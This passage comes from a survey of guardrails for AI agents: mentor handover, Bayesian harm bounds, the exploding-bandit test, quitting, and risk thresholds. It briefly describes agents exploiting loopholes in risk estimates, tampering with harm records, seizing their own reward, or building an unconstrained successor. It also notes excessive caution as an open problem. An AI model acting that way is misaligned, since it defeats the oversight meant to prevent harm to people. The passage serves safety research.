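The agent can also create a situation in which the mentor's ordinary behaviour triggers the event. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails only 0.5. They prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of $\beta$. An observer who sees only the choices will therefore eventually become 99% sure that the coin is biased. Let $E$ be this event. For $\beta$ close enough to 1, the theorem implies that the agent probably does not take the final step towards $E$, so the mentor probably does, by flipping heads after the agent has brought the observer close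 to certainty. This is harmless with coins, but it means that a mentor who is safe when working alone may not be safe when taking over from the agent.

### Rejecting actions above a harm threshold

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that is separate from the agent. It can block any agent's actions and needs only a probability of harm. A theory $\tau$ gives the probabilities of all observations, and harm is a binary event ($H=1$ if it happens). The guardrail estimates an upper bound on the probability of harm from an action and rejects the action if the bound exceeds a threshold $C$.

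The simpler version of the bound assumes that the observations $D$ are independent draws from one fixed distribution. For a proposed action in its context, $x$, the guardrail finds the theory

$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_\tau\; P(\tau\mid D)\,P(H=1\mid x,\tau,D)$$

and uses that theory's probability of harm. With enough data, the true theory becomes more probable than any other. A less probable theory can then win the maximisation only by predicting more harm than the true one, so the estimate is high enough.

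The bound can fail before that point. Suppose the true theory has probability 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 0.5, while a false theory has probability 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.06. Multiplying each theory's probability by its predicted probability of harm gives 0.05 for the true theory and 0.054 for the false one, so the guardrail selects the false theory and underestimates the risk by a factor of about eight. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures eventually stop, but they don't show when.

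An agent's data are not independent, because what it observes depends on what it did before. For this case, the guardrail ranks theories from most to least probable and keeps the $k$-th if

$$P(\tau_k\mid D)\;\ge\;\alpha\sum_{j\le k}P(\tau_j\mid D).$$

It then uses the highest probability of harm under any theory it has kept. With $\alpha=0.05$ and the probabilities in the table above, it would keep A, B and C. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound holds at every step and for every action. The proof resembles the one for Gaussian process error bars. The inverse of the true theory's probability never rises on average, so the chance that this probability ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$.

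This version needs no minimum amount of data, which makes it much more useful for safe exploration. But the threshold $C$ applies to each action separately, so small risks can still add up. Bengio and colleagues calculate that a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of harm.

### The exploding bandit

They tested the guardrails on a simulated bandit, a repeated choice between ten options called arms. Each arm has a known list of ten zeros and ones, and a single hidden list of the same length determines the rewards. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where its list and the hidden list both have a 1, and each reward varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Arms with higher average rewards are therefore more likely to cause an explosion. An episode also ends after 25 steps or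 if the guardrail rejects every arm.

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared four kinds of guardrail:

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| True probability of harm | Almost no explosions at low $C$, but many at $C=0.1$ |
| Average over all theories | No explosions at low $C$, frequent ones at higher $C$; usually less reward than with the true probability |
| Bound for dependent data | Few explosions and little reward at low $\alpha$; frequent explosions at $\alpha$ near 1 |
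| Bound for independent data | About as cautious as the bound for dependent data at low $\alpha$ |

At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the worst-case guardrail did about as well as simple averaging, though sometimes with more explosions and less reward. These values also lack a useful guarantee. The 1,024 possible hidden lists are equally likely at first, so the theorem guarantees nothing once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00005, and at very low values the guardrail rejected almost everything.

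The result is discouraging because this problem is so favourable to the method. The true theory is on the list, and there are few enough theories to calculate every probability directly. Ending the episode is also harmless, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when refusing to act is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems, and suggest a mentor could demonstrate which actions are harmless.

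### Later agents with mentors

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes an agent pessimistic without searching for the worst model. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. The agent averages its expected value over all its models, and a mentor takes over whenever that average is $-1$ or lower. If a disaster means receiving $-L$ forever, the mentor takes over once the disaster's probability reaches $2/(L+1)$, which is 0.2% for $L=999$. After a period of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme and could lose far more.

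The agent also hands over to mentors at random times, less and less often, to learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove a rate of learning, which the 2020 paper lacked: the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor on only about $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. They also prove that the agent never causes an event before a mentor does if $L$ is at least a constant times $2^K$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event. An event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an $L$ of at least about $10^{30}$, even without the constant. Their upper bound on the expected number of safety handovers is proportional to $L$. For this $L$, a discount factor of 0.99 and a true environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about $10^{35}$ steps. The real number may be far smaller, but the theorem does not establish that.

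They acknowledge that the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, and that it might build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor may be unable to stop. They cite SOOPER as one of the methods that can distinguish opportunities from dangers, and note that this requires additional assumptions about the environment.

Their measure of performance can also miss irreversible damage. It compares the agent with what a mentor could achieve from the agent's present situation, so an agent that has already ruined everything counts as doing well if no mentor could do better from there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) instead compares an agent and a mentor that each start from the beginning. The paper illustrates the problem with a choice between two unmarked actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low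 reward forever. No agent can reliably choose correctly without help or prior knowledge.

Their agent does not need a probability distribution over world models. It assumes that what is right in one state is nearly right in similar states. When it considers an action, it looks for a state within a set distance in which the mentor chose that action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. Otherwise it acts alone, except that it occasionally asks the mentor at random to help it learn.

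Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average loss per step compared with the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks for help, both go to zero. The speed depends heavily on the number of state dimensions $n$. Ignoring constants, their upper bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks for help is $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ after $T$ steps. After a million steps, this bound is about 25% for four dimensions and 93% for a hundred. They consider the algorithm not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of similarity and a mentor who is always available.

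### Doing nothing

Doing nothing takes fewer resources than consulting a mentor. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gave language-model agents the option to quit a task and tested them on ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky tasks with software tools. Quitting made the agents significantly safer and only slightly less helpful. The paper describes quitting as a coarse response, because an agent could often resolve an ambiguous instruction by asking a question.

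Quitting halfway can also do damage, for example if the agent has deleted old files but not yet saved the new ones. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by comparing the risk of an output with the risk of withholding it. Its guardrail withholds the output if it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold, and withholding can trigger a safe fallback policy. SAILR similarly compares an action with its backup, but uses the difference in risk. On the log-odds scale, an increase of two percentage points counts as 0.20 if the risk starts at 10%, and as 3.06 if it starts at 0.1%. The guardrail therefore tolerates much more added risk when the situation is already dangerous.

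Another approach replaces the world model with labelled examples. *CORA* (2026) scores the risk of each action a phone-operating agent proposes, and executes the action only if the score is below a threshold. It sets the threshold using $n$ examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. To keep the expected rate of executed harmful actions within 1%, the number of harmful examples that would pass, plus one, must be at most 1% of $n+1$. With 999 examples, at most nine harmful ones may pass. This is far easier to compute than a worst case over theories, but it assumes that future actions resemble the examples, and an agent that explores will soon violate that assumption. A rate of 1% would also allow an agent that proposes 100 actions a day to cause harm once a day on average.

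### What a general world model would have to provide

The racing car example's rule of considering the worst plausible model and keeping a fallback applies to general world models with little change, but its conditions are difficult to meet.

Computing the probabilities is the most obvious problem. Cohen and Hutter concede that their agent is tractable only with very simple lists of models, and expect it to benefit from any progress in approximate Bayesian reasoning. The agent with golden handcuffs is not computable, although Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate it. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues proposed training neural networks to estimate the probabilities and to find cautious theories quickly. They also asked how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the resulting risk estimate. This is the model exploitation problem again, and a more capable agent would presumably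 be better at finding loopholes.

Harm is also harder to measure than a collision. *SafeCommit* (2026) tests an agent's actions against a set of plausible worlds, but people specify by hand which actions are safe in which world. Bengio and colleagues would prefer to describe harm in ordinary language and keep several interpretations of the description, so that the guardrail does not depend on a single wrong one.

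An agent might also tamper with the record of harm. A theory that predicts actual harm and one that predicts recorded harm agree until the record is first wrong, so the data before then cannot distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues point out that a guardrail with a small enough $\alpha$ probably keeps both theories until that point. If the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about an agent that could seize control of its own reward, but only as informal motivation.

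The hardest condition to check is that the agent's list of models includes the true one. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and an agent that considers only two theories, one that favours heads and one that favours tails by the same amount. The agent's confidence swings forever between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other. Cohen and Hutter include every computable model, which makes the assumption easy to accept but the calculation infeasible. *SafeCommit* has a more realistic goal, because its list needs to include only the differences between worlds that affect which actions are safe, but someone still has to think of the rare hazards.

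A model that is good enough for the agent's task may not include the accidents that a safety check has to predict. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent's good performance shows only that its implied model is accurate for the transitions its success depends on. The paper makes no claim about other transitions, which may include these accidents.

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues is part of the Scientist AI programme, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presented as a safer alternative to building agents. It responds to the objection about limited data and computing power by using safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. Its main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. The theorem defines safety relative to the probabilities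 that an ideal reasoner would assign given the data, and leaves open whether those data reveal the relevant hazards. It excludes harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data, the kind that pessimism about plausible models is meant to prevent.
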